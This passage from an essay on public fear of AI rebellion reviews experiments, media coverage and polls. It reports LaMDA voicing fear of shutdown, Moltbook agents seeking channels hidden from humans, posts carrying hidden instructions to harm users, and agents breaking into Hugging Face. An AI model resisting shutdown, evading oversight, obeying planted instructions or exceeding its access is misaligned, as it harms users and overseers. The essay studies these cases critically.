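Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the two. Pauketat works at the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings (Pauketat 2021, *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*), so the institute has a stake in how people react to machines that seem to feel. The team published its hypotheses before running the experiments, which limits how far that stake could influence the analysis.

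Across three pilot studies, 374 Americans first answered questions about autonomy, sentience and the descriptions planned for the main experiments. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom and control, sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness, and both with free will. In the four main experiments, a total of 2,702 participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

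In one version, Corion is autonomous. When a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, it turns itself on, stops its calculations and decides to read about wind instead. In another, it is sentient, and the breeze gives it intense pleasure. In matching versions, it lacks these abilities. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so Corion had both abilities, one or neither. Participants then rated, among other things, how harmful AI in general might be and how much it deserved respectful treatment.

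The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Those for the last two experiments are converted from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on threat | Sentience on threat | Autonomy on moral treatment | Sentience on moral treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied | 0.44 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 | Not varied | 0.24, just short of significance |
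| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | No significant effect | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | No significant effect | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Autonomy made machines seem more threatening in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. The effects of autonomy were small, and smallest in the largest experiment, where it accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in answers.

Moral concern showed the opposite pattern, though less clearly. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increased it more than autonomy did, and the third experiment supports them. But the two effects on moral treatment were nearly equal in the fourth experiment, and autonomy had the larger effect in a comparison of the first experiment with the second. Sentience had the larger effect on a separate measure, of whether fairness applies to AI, in the last two experiments. In the fourth, people showed the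 least moral concern for a Corion with neither ability, and only a little more for a Corion with both abilities than for a Corion with one.

Sentience had a larger average effect across all outcomes (0.90) than autonomy did (0.70). But that average includes ratings of Corion's mind, where the effects were by far the largest, so it doesn't mean that sentience frightened people more.

Sentience may have raised threat in the second experiment because participants inferred autonomy from it. Those told only that Corion could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those told it couldn't. In the later experiments, participants also read whether Corion was autonomous, which left less room for that inference, and the effect of sentience on threat disappeared. Exploratory analyses of the fourth experiment fit this explanation. Pauketat and colleagues offer another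 explanation, that news about AI had changed by the third experiment, after the release of ChatGPT. People may also struggle to picture a machine that feels but can't act for itself, since fiction has few examples.

If the first explanation is right, people who say they fear conscious machines may mostly fear independent ones, because they expect a conscious machine to have a will of its own. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might become conscious could be picturing a system that no longer takes orders. Consciousness would still affect how people think the machine should be treated, and it could make them uneasy, as Gray and Wegner found. Pauketat and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI that could both think and feel was scarier than one that could do only one of these, so feelings may add to the fear of a capable machine. In Pauketat and colleagues' third experiment, a Corion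 with both abilities raised more concern about harm than one that was only sentient, but the difference did not reappear in the fourth.

Popular fear is partly a response to autonomy, which brings it a little closer to the misalignment account, where the danger comes from a system's goals rather than its feelings. Corion drops its assigned task for a goal of its own, a very small-scale case of misalignment. But Corion is described as choosing freely, as a person would. A misaligned system doesn't need that freedom, because it could do harm by sticking to the goal it learned in training.

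Feeling more threatened didn't reliably make people want more regulation. Autonomy had no significant effect on support for banning advanced AI. Sentience increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

In the first two experiments, participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped work. Many fictional revolts start in a similar way. But all participants read about the same treatment, so the experiments can't show whether people expect an AI to resent it. To find out, researchers would have to vary how the boss behaves and ask participants what they think Corion will do next.

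### What a demand for equal rights could add

Neither Corion nor the robots in the other experiments ask for anything, so any conclusion about a machine that demands equal rights is an inference from how people react to a robot's appearance, ability and independence.

A machine's demand for rights could plausibly pose a realistic threat and an identity threat at once. The League of Humanity in *R.U.R.* wanted robots to have the vote and a wage. Robots with wages could compete with people for property, and people might lose elections to robots if factories could produce voters. A right to refuse orders or to stay switched on would take away a means of control. These are all realistic threats. A machine that claimed to be equal would also pose an identity threat, because it would be asking to join a category that people had kept for themselves.

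Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, people who claim to belong to a group without meeting its criteria, such as a self-described vegetarian who eats meat. Members of the group tend to react harshly when they find out. A machine that demands human rights fits the comparison more closely than an android does, because it is claiming to belong among humans, while an android doesn't choose to look human. Unlike an impostor, though, the machine could admit what it is and argue that this shouldn't matter. That might threaten human identity more than a disguise would, because exposing it as a machine would no longer settle whether it belongs.

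A demand is also a sign of autonomy, at least if nobody appears to have told the machine to make it. Pauketat and colleagues' results suggest that it should then make AI seem slightly more threatening, but also more capable of feeling and so more deserving of concern. They cite other research in which people who saw AI as autonomous were more supportive of giving it rights such as free speech. The same demand could therefore both frighten people and gain their support. Data's hearing in *Star Trek*, for example, invites sympathy for a machine that its owners would rather keep under control.

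The closest evidence comes from a survey by Enz and colleagues, which Ferrari and colleagues describe. People reacted negatively to hypothetical scenarios in which robots had the same rights as humans, such as citizenship. They also reacted negatively to robots working as school teachers and grading tests, so the objection wasn't specific to rights. The robots in the scenarios already had their rights, so the survey doesn't show whether people would mind more if robots asked for them.

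How threatening a machine seems may also depend on what it asks for. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people felt more threatened when nonhumans had capacities that seem uniquely human, such as autonomy, than when they had capacities shared with animals, such as feeling pain. By that reasoning, a machine that begged not to be hurt would threaten human identity less than one that asked to govern itself, because people already accept that animals can suffer and still don't regard them as equals.

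## How the news uses the rebellion story, and what films and news do to beliefs

The robots in those experiments never asked for anything, but news outlets have reported on real AI systems that seemed to. In 2022, an engineer at Google claimed that the company's chatbot had asked him to get it a lawyer. In early 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) appeared to want a place to talk where people couldn't listen. In both cases people had influenced what the systems wrote, but headlines presented it as what the machines wanted.

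### From a technical event to a rebellion story

Similar stories had appeared before. In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to negotiate with each other over books, hats and balls. The training gave the bots no reason to stick to English, so they drifted into a shorthand. According to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), a line such as "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the bot would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they adjusted the experiment and carried on, but the Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language".

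The headline is partly accurate, since the bots developed a code and the researchers stopped it. But "invent" suggests a plan, when the bots had only settled into wording that got them good deals, and "shuts down" suggests alarm. Many reports went further and implied that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had gone rogue.

Pauketat and colleagues found that people tend to assume that an independent machine has feelings. Verbs of intention, as in a report that bots "want" privacy, may therefore also lead readers to conclude that the bots can feel.

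A news image can suggest a machine revolt even when the article never mentions one. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing for Good Authority, note that news outlets have used images of the Terminator to illustrate articles about a possible UN treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty debate is about weapons that could kill without a human making the decision. Such a weapon could do terrible harm while working as designed, whereas the Terminator comes from a story about a computer that turns on its makers.

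Journalists use film comparisons partly because they have little else to compare AI with. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, attributes the habit to the availability heuristic, the tendency to reason from the examples that come to mind most easily. Examples of a new technology threatening to end the world are rare in history but common in fiction. Experts also make film comparisons. In a Financial Times essay warning about "God-like AI", Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, compared its development to research that makes viruses more dangerous and also mentioned *Jurassic Park*.

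Reporters can also turn a technical event into a rebellion story by quoting a chatbot. A chatbot can produce thousands of sentences a day, and one that sounds like a threat is enough for the story.

AI researchers often complain about such coverage. In interviews for *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a small pilot study, nine of ten British researchers and four of eight Canadian ones talked about hype. One described a culture of reporting AI as though it were "from the films". In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one specialist said that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. These interviews show how some people who work on AI see the coverage, but they don't measure how much of it fits their descriptions.

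### What most AI news is about

Researchers can measure coverage by sorting a sample of articles by topic or frame. A frame is a choice of how to present an issue, including what caused it, who is to blame and what should be done. The rebellion story is a frame in which the machine's resentment is the cause. A report on a product launch uses a different frame, presenting AI as a business opportunity.

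Before ChatGPT, the AI news coverage that researchers sampled focused mainly on business and benefits. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles from six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined 399 articles from five newspapers, published between 2009 and 2018. Business and technology were the main topics, and the articles discussed benefits more often than risks, though they were more specific about the risks.

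The New York Times also came to associate AI with more ordinary things. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) summarises an analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of the newspaper. Its articles linked AI to space weapons in 1986, science fiction in the 1990s, search engines in 2006 and driverless vehicles in 2016.

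Coverage may have become darker since then. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025, refers to the media's growing focus on the dangers of AI. But those dangers can include job losses, fraud and surveillance as well as revolt, so darker coverage doesn't necessarily mean more rebellion stories.

### LaMDA and the lawyer

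In 2022, Google researchers were testing chatbots based on LaMDA, the company's language model for conversation, for hate speech and other toxic output. The testing convinced one of them, Blake Lemoine, that LaMDA was a person. He published transcripts of his conversations with it, and Google put him on leave.

Lemoine (2022) explains in the introduction to the transcript *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a colleague combined several chats into one interview, editing some of their own prompts for readability but never LaMDA's replies. In one edited prompt, Lemoine says he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA's reply begins with "Absolutely" and says that it is a person. The prompt had already suggested both that LaMDA was sentient and that it wanted more people to know.

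Two later replies sound more like the rebellion story. When Lemoine asks what LaMDA is afraid of, the reply is that it fears being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". When he suggests that studying LaMDA might teach researchers about people, the reply is that it objects to being used and doesn't want to be "an expendable tool". Quoted on their own, these lines read like a servant's complaint. But in the transcript, Lemoine then promises to make sure others treat LaMDA well, and the reply is that it likes and trusts him.

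Other replies make the transcript hard to take as testimony, because they refer to an invented experience, and the fear of death could be invented too. LaMDA's text mentions the joy of spending time with friends and family, and describes meditating every day. When Lemoine points out that it has also described being in a classroom, which he knows never happened, the reply is that it was trying to empathise.

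News reports disagreed about whose idea it was to hire a lawyer for LaMDA. Wired first reported that Lemoine had hired one, and Fortune (2022) then covered his correction that LaMDA had asked him to. TechRadar's headline, *Google's AI hires a lawyer, but it's me who needs a counselor*, presented the machine as the client, and the article joked that LaMDA had "lawyered up". This framing came partly from Lemoine, who insisted that the idea was LaMDA's. Two of these outlets also reported that Google rejected his claims, but someone who saw only the headline would have thought that a machine had taken legal action, much as Data does in *Star Trek*.

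LaMDA's training could explain its replies without any feelings. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google paid people to rate how sensible, specific, interesting and safe the model's responses were. Developers then trained LaMDA to predict those ratings, and it gave the response with the highest predicted score. Agreeing with Lemoine's assumption probably seemed sensible in context, and a fear of death is more interesting than no fear. LaMDA had also learned from text full of people describing their feelings. Hall's *The Gospel according to LaMDA* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calling the system "a spreadsheet for words".

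Still, explaining how LaMDA produced its replies doesn't quite settle whether it felt anything. The Prindle Institute (2022), which covers ethics in the news, noted that researchers disagreed about whether sentience could emerge in a system that tracks statistical correlations between words. The transcript can't show who is right, because a model trained on human writing could produce the same sentences with or without feelings. The request for a lawyer is even harder to judge, since the press heard about it from Lemoine and the exact wording of his prompts would matter.

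### Moltbook and the threatened purge

Unlike in the LaMDA case, where readers knew who was talking to the machine, readers of Moltbook often couldn't tell whether a person was involved. The site opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, though people could read it. Within days, posts under agents' names discussed the agents' consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Others appeared to be requests for encrypted channels that people couldn't read.

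Kahn quotes a science website's headline, "A social network for AI threatens a 'total purge' of humanity". Another site reported that an AI was urging others to invent a secret language. Elon Musk saw the early stages of the "singularity", a point at which AI would advance beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was impressed and shared a viral post about agents planning a platform that people couldn't read.

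Posts hostile to humanity were rare. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, searched 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks for keywords tied to six themes that had attracted attention. Anti-human content, the subject of the purge headline, made up 0.43% of posts before a security breach forced the site offline and 0.06% after it reopened. Consciousness came up much more often, in about 10% of posts before the shutdown and 4% afterwards.

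Some of the alarming posts may not have come from agents. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. People could post under an agent's name. In NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, a Wiz researcher said that several widely shared screenshots did not show autonomous behaviour. Kahn reports that another researcher investigated the three most viral screenshots about private communication. The researcher traced two to human accounts advertising AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that had never existed.

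Complex reported that a man named Peter Girnus said he wrote the manifesto behind Karpathy's viral post himself, in 20 minutes. His claim is unverified, and he could have made it up for attention.

Li tried to estimate the human role from the timing of posts. Moltbook instructed agents to check the site at regular intervals of at least four hours, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Four gaps of four hours give a score of 0. Gaps of one, one, one and 13 hours have the same average but a score above 1, which Li treats as a sign that a person was prompting the agent.

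Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% scored above 1, meaning their timing was irregular, and 15.3% scored below 0.5, the range Li considers autonomous. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all came from accounts with irregular timing, and the first anti-human post came from an account that scored 0.88. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account. One theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today".

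Li's evidence isn't strong enough to support the conclusion that people were overwhelmingly responsible for the viral stories. Li couldn't check the accuracy of the timing scores because nobody knew which posts people had prompted. An agent might post irregularly because of a faulty server or because it found nothing to reply to. The method also leaves out the 82% of accounts with fewer than five posts.

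Li relies on the shutdown as a test, because the operators had to reconnect their agents afterwards, but describes it inconsistently. Li gives its length as 44 hours, although the stated start and end are about 68 hours apart, and says in one place that human-run accounts returned first and in another that the automatic ones did. The open database is better evidence, but it shows only that people could have written the posts.

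Agents could also have written such posts without anyone telling them to rebel. Kahn points out that language models learn from huge amounts of text, including a lot of science fiction, so an agent on a forum for robots is likely to write what robots write in stories. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiment, noted that the training text probably also included news coverage of his bots' "secret language", and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". When one agent posts about robot consciousness, others read the post and write similar replies. Asking for a private channel is also ordinary behavior on Reddit, where people often ask to continue a conversation in private messages.

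Unlike Batra's bots, the agents on Moltbook were not learning from their conversations. Their underlying models had finished training, so a shared code would not have earned them better deals. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggested another explanation for one agent's activity, "excessive AI loyalty" to its human user, perhaps with some direct human control.

It is still unknown how much of Moltbook came from people and how much from imitation. What the agents could do matters more than what they intended. They had access to their users' computers, and according to an analysis that Kahn cites, 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions that could make an agent harm its own user. An agent that copies a fictional plot could do real damage if it acts the plot out. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* identifies the main risk as letting such agents run without meaningful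 human oversight. Later that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would be wrong to dismiss every report of misbehaving agents as theatre because of Moltbook.

### Do films and news change what people believe?

Some people trace their ideas about AI to films, which can make them worry about it or take it less seriously. In *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People*, an interviewee attributed their mixed feelings about AI to a *Mission: Impossible* film with a dangerous AI called the Entity. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a participant had probably first learned of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, but thought it belonged to "a fantasy world". However, people can't know what they would have thought without the films.

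Nader and colleagues used a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 to examine whether people's beliefs about AI were related to where they got their information about it. Of those surveyed, 51% said AI could replace human jobs, 19% said it could take over the world and 7% said it could feel emotion. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

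Belief in a takeover was related to whether people found AI in entertainment realistic, but not strongly. The percentages below come from the published counts and leave out people who took neither side on realism. The last two rows also leave out people who were neutral on the questions in those rows.

| Belief | Finds AI in entertainment realistic | Finds it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
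| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The difference in the first row may be due to chance. Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant (p = 0.005), but a standard chi-square test on the four published counts gives a p-value of about 0.19. Their test may have included the people who took neither side. The relationship with affection is much stronger, and people who found fictional AI realistic were also more optimistic. This is the opposite of what we would expect if films mainly spread fear.

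Respondents also distinguished between films. Only 35% found the AI in the *Terminator* films realistic and 29% the AI in *The Matrix*, compared with 54% for *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system. But 51% found *I, Robot*, which has a robot uprising, realistic, so people weren't simply rejecting the rebellion story.

The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what. Films might persuade people that AI can love them, but people who already hold that belief might also find such films more convincing. Age or education could affect both the belief and how convincing people find the films.

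Other surveys have the same limitation, and several link science fiction to enthusiasm. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't yet exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and transforming other planets so people could live there. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both, with coefficients of 0.31 for mind uploading and 0.16 for transforming planets, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, politics and overall viewing. People who followed science news closely were also more supportive, with coefficients of 0.42 and 0.41, respectively.

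Some of this fiction is frightening. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps uploaded minds as imprisoned servants. Such a story can still make a technology vivid and seem achievable, although people who like new technology may also choose to watch more science fiction. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, also found more support for AI among people who watched more science fiction.

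In an experiment published in 2018, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had been reminded of science fiction. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more opposed to them.

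Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave philosophical, moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

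The experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films, not the effect of the films themselves. The researchers couldn't control which films people had seen, so the finding about heavy viewers is a correlation, and people who already worried about robots may have sought out such films. The lack of an overall effect also doesn't prove that decades of films made no difference, because one more mention of the Terminator may add little if nearly everyone already knows it. The result is better evidence against the complaint that campaigners frighten the public with a phrase.

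Headlines are easier to test because researchers can decide who reads them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about that risk but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout.

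Headlines can therefore change how worried people say they are, at least briefly. But headlines about catastrophe don't necessarily mention a conscious machine or a demand for rights, so the experiments don't test the rebellion story itself. To test it, researchers would need to describe the same incident to all participants, telling some that a system "refused to be switched off" and others that it "continued running after a stop command". They would then ask participants whether they thought the system had feelings, whether it was dangerous and what the law should do about it.

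### The same film for opposite policies

Films have had a clearer influence on how people talk about AI than on what they think governments should do. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". According to Reynolds (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he was asking what would happen when a machine could kill, and how people would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster.

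Campaigners against autonomous weapons use similar images to argue for a ban, whereas Work used the Terminator to warn about falling behind rivals who build such weapons. We can therefore infer little about which policy someone favours from their mention of the film. The comparison does affect which machines people discuss. Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators diverts attention from software that sorts data and helps people choose targets. The technology company Palantir said that its software was already informing targeting decisions in Ukraine.

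In at least one case, a comparison to fiction became part of a political dispute. Nader and colleagues report that the New York police acquired a robotic dog in 2020, which reminded many residents of the machines that hunt people in another episode of *Black Mirror*. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they objected to the robot, and the police cancelled the contract in April 2021. But people can also oppose a police robot over cost or surveillance, so it is hard to say whether the contract would have survived if nobody had seen the episode.

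## What the public says it fears

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they saw some risk of AI threatening human survival. They could have been thinking of a machine that resents its owners, a machine with a badly chosen goal, or a terrorist using a chatbot. To find out whether the public fears AI that demands rights, we need to know how worried people are, which harms worry them, how they expect a catastrophe to happen, and what they think of rights for AI. These questions need separate answers because we can infer little about one from the answer to another.

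### How worried people are

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. Of these, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

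The first three groups add up to the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Without the people who chose "moderate", the total is 37%, and we don't know what probability those people had in mind. According to The Blaze, the most worried 17% believed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while according to Landymore they were almost certain that it could. The second claim is much weaker, since someone can be sure that a nuclear war could destroy their city without expecting one. Politico's own summary, which Common Dreams quotes, uses "could".

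Respondents had also just heard alarming news about AI. A researcher had quit the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to slow down. Only 26% thought AI leaders issued such warnings as a marketing stunt. Worry was common in both parties, with 60% of Donald Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's seeing at least a moderate risk.

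Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, even though that question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons. The wording may explain much of the gap, because "could potentially threaten" sets a lower bar than "will cause", though the polls also took place at different times.

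People can think a catastrophe is likely without treating it as urgent. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two.

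These voters may not care, as the title suggests, but there are other explanations. Some may have given a dramatic answer that they don't really believe. Others may believe it but think the danger is much further off than next month's rent, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. The survey was done before the news about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, so AI may have become a higher priority since.

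Many people do want AI development to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, also from September, in which 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In October, 64% told another pollster that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

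None of these figures measures what people expect AI to do. Someone who fears an engineered virus and someone who fears a robot army can both call the risk significant, and someone who wants a slowdown may mainly want to keep their job.

### The harms people name

When pollsters ask whether people are concerned about a particular harm, many say yes to harms they would never have thought of themselves. An open question, which people answer in their own words, is a better way to learn what is on their minds. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used an open question to ask AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. They received 3,718 answers in June and July 2024 and assigned each to up to three categories.

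No single worry dominated among the researchers. The most common was malicious use, such as crime (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 4.0% named alignment and control, the category closest to misalignment, and 3% named existential risk. More researchers worried about the public misunderstanding AI (5.4%) or about hype (5.1%) than about losing control of AI. One complained that people treat AI as an evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

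At least one respondent, a researcher, mentioned the rebellion story only to rule it out, writing that they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. O'Donovan and colleagues classified the answer as malicious use.

The 97% of AI researchers who did not name existential risk as their main worry do not necessarily dismiss it. The question allowed each person one main worry, so a researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction but expects a flood of fake videos next year could reasonably have written about the videos. The result is therefore compatible with the 2023 survey in which many researchers took power-seeking AI seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. Their own question avoids asking for predictions,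 but it doesn't measure how seriously researchers take their second or third worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from only 4,260 of the 99,516 people they invited, about 4%. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey rather than the number who finished it. The researchers they surveyed answered two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and more of them might name loss of control today.

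O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers with the British public using a list of possible harms from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. The researchers came from 92 countries, so the comparison with Britain is rough, but the team found no substantial differences when it checked the British researchers separately.

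The groups disagreed far more about the benefits. In the same comparison, 36% of the public, but less than 1% of researchers, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. People who build a technology have more reason to see its uses and to want others to see them.

The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in the United States. In a comparison published in 2025, 64% of the public but only 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information, with 66% of the public and 70% of experts extremely or very concerned.

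Later polls suggest that concern about jobs is still widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March before the September poll of the same title, reported that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs. The table lists such figures beside the researchers' answers, but the two columns can't be compared directly because each researcher named one main worry in their own words, while the public responded to a worry the pollsters named.

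| Worry | AI researchers' main worry, in their own words | American public, when pollsters raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 7.1% | 7 in 10 expect AI to cut jobs |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 84% concerned about technology's effect on it |
| Loss of control | 4.0% | 33% more concerned about autonomous AI agents than about people using AI |
| Human extinction | 3% | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
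| Revolt by resentful AI | Not among the 15 most common categories | No separate figure in these polls |

Extinction ranks low among the researchers' concerns and high among the public's, but much of that difference may come from how the two groups were asked. Researchers named their own worries, and 3% named extinction. The public was given a statement about human survival, and 73% said they were concerned. If both groups had been asked in the same way, the figures would probably have been much closer. When Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, they most often said that AI would weaken people's skills and relationships, which is a very different fear from AI rebelling against humans.

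One result comes closer to the identity threat that psychologists measured with androids. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". But people could also agree because they worry about fraud, for example when they can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a product review. Slightly more people (65.9%) agreed that AI would allow humanity to push beyond its limits, so many must have agreed with both statements.

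### How people expect AI to cause a catastrophe

Quinnipiac's September poll also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing harm. More people chose humans, by 52% to 33%. Most of the rest had no opinion, though 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll from the same month that asked about the two worries separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

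The CBS result shows why we shouldn't read the 33% as the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI. Quinnipiac made people choose, so someone who feared both but feared criminals a little more counted toward the 52%. In both polls, people were more afraid of other people than of autonomous AI, even after a summer of news about AI agents misbehaving.

Neither poll shows why people think an autonomous AI would do harm. One respondent might imagine an agent that hacks a hospital because it is tired of taking orders, while another might imagine an agent that does so because the hospital's computers would help it finish a task. Both would choose autonomous agents in the poll. The 33% therefore combines fears of rebellion, misalignment and simple malfunction.

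*Scary Robots*, the British survey from 2019, came closer to asking about a revolt. It presented people with the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction, including the fear of an uprising. People were most familiar with ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only the ideas of AI making life easier and AI extending life made people more excited than concerned. The other two hopes, gratification and dominance, caused more concern than excitement.

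The survey also asked people what AI was, and 42% gave a plausible definition, while 25% thought it meant robots. So before ChatGPT, many British adults knew the idea of AI overpowering people, and a sizeable minority pictured AI with a body. But the eight ideas did not include a demand for rights, and an AI can become more powerful than humans without resenting them. Millions of people have since used ChatGPT, which has no body, so the 25% figure may be well out of date.

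The best detailed account of how people expect AI to cause a catastrophe covers a group very unlike the public. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) studies what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast have said about AI risk. Fridman interviews scientists, technology executives and other public figures at length. His guests have included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated. The September 2026 version of the paper covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

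Truong and colleagues treated each opinion as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. They used language models to extract the chains from summaries of what each guest said, including premises the guest left unstated, and then to group chains that relied on the same causes. The comparison of optimists and pessimists about human survival included 106 pessimistic chains, and the table shows some of the groups they formed.

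| How AI leads to catastrophe | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for humans | 14 | 12 |
| Technology grows faster than people's ability to control it | 11 | 10 |
| AI improves itself and escapes human control | 10 | 10 |
| A few organisations or states use AI to control everyone else | 7 | 7 |
| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them | 7 | 6 |
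| A hostile AI uprising destroys humanity | 4 | 4 |

In the uprising chain, AI or robots gain autonomy or escape control, become hostile like Frankenstein's creature or Skynet, then attack their creators and destroy or nearly destroy humanity. The chain doesn't explain why they become hostile. The largest group instead gives the misalignment account, in which the AI seeks resources and its own survival because of instrumental convergence.

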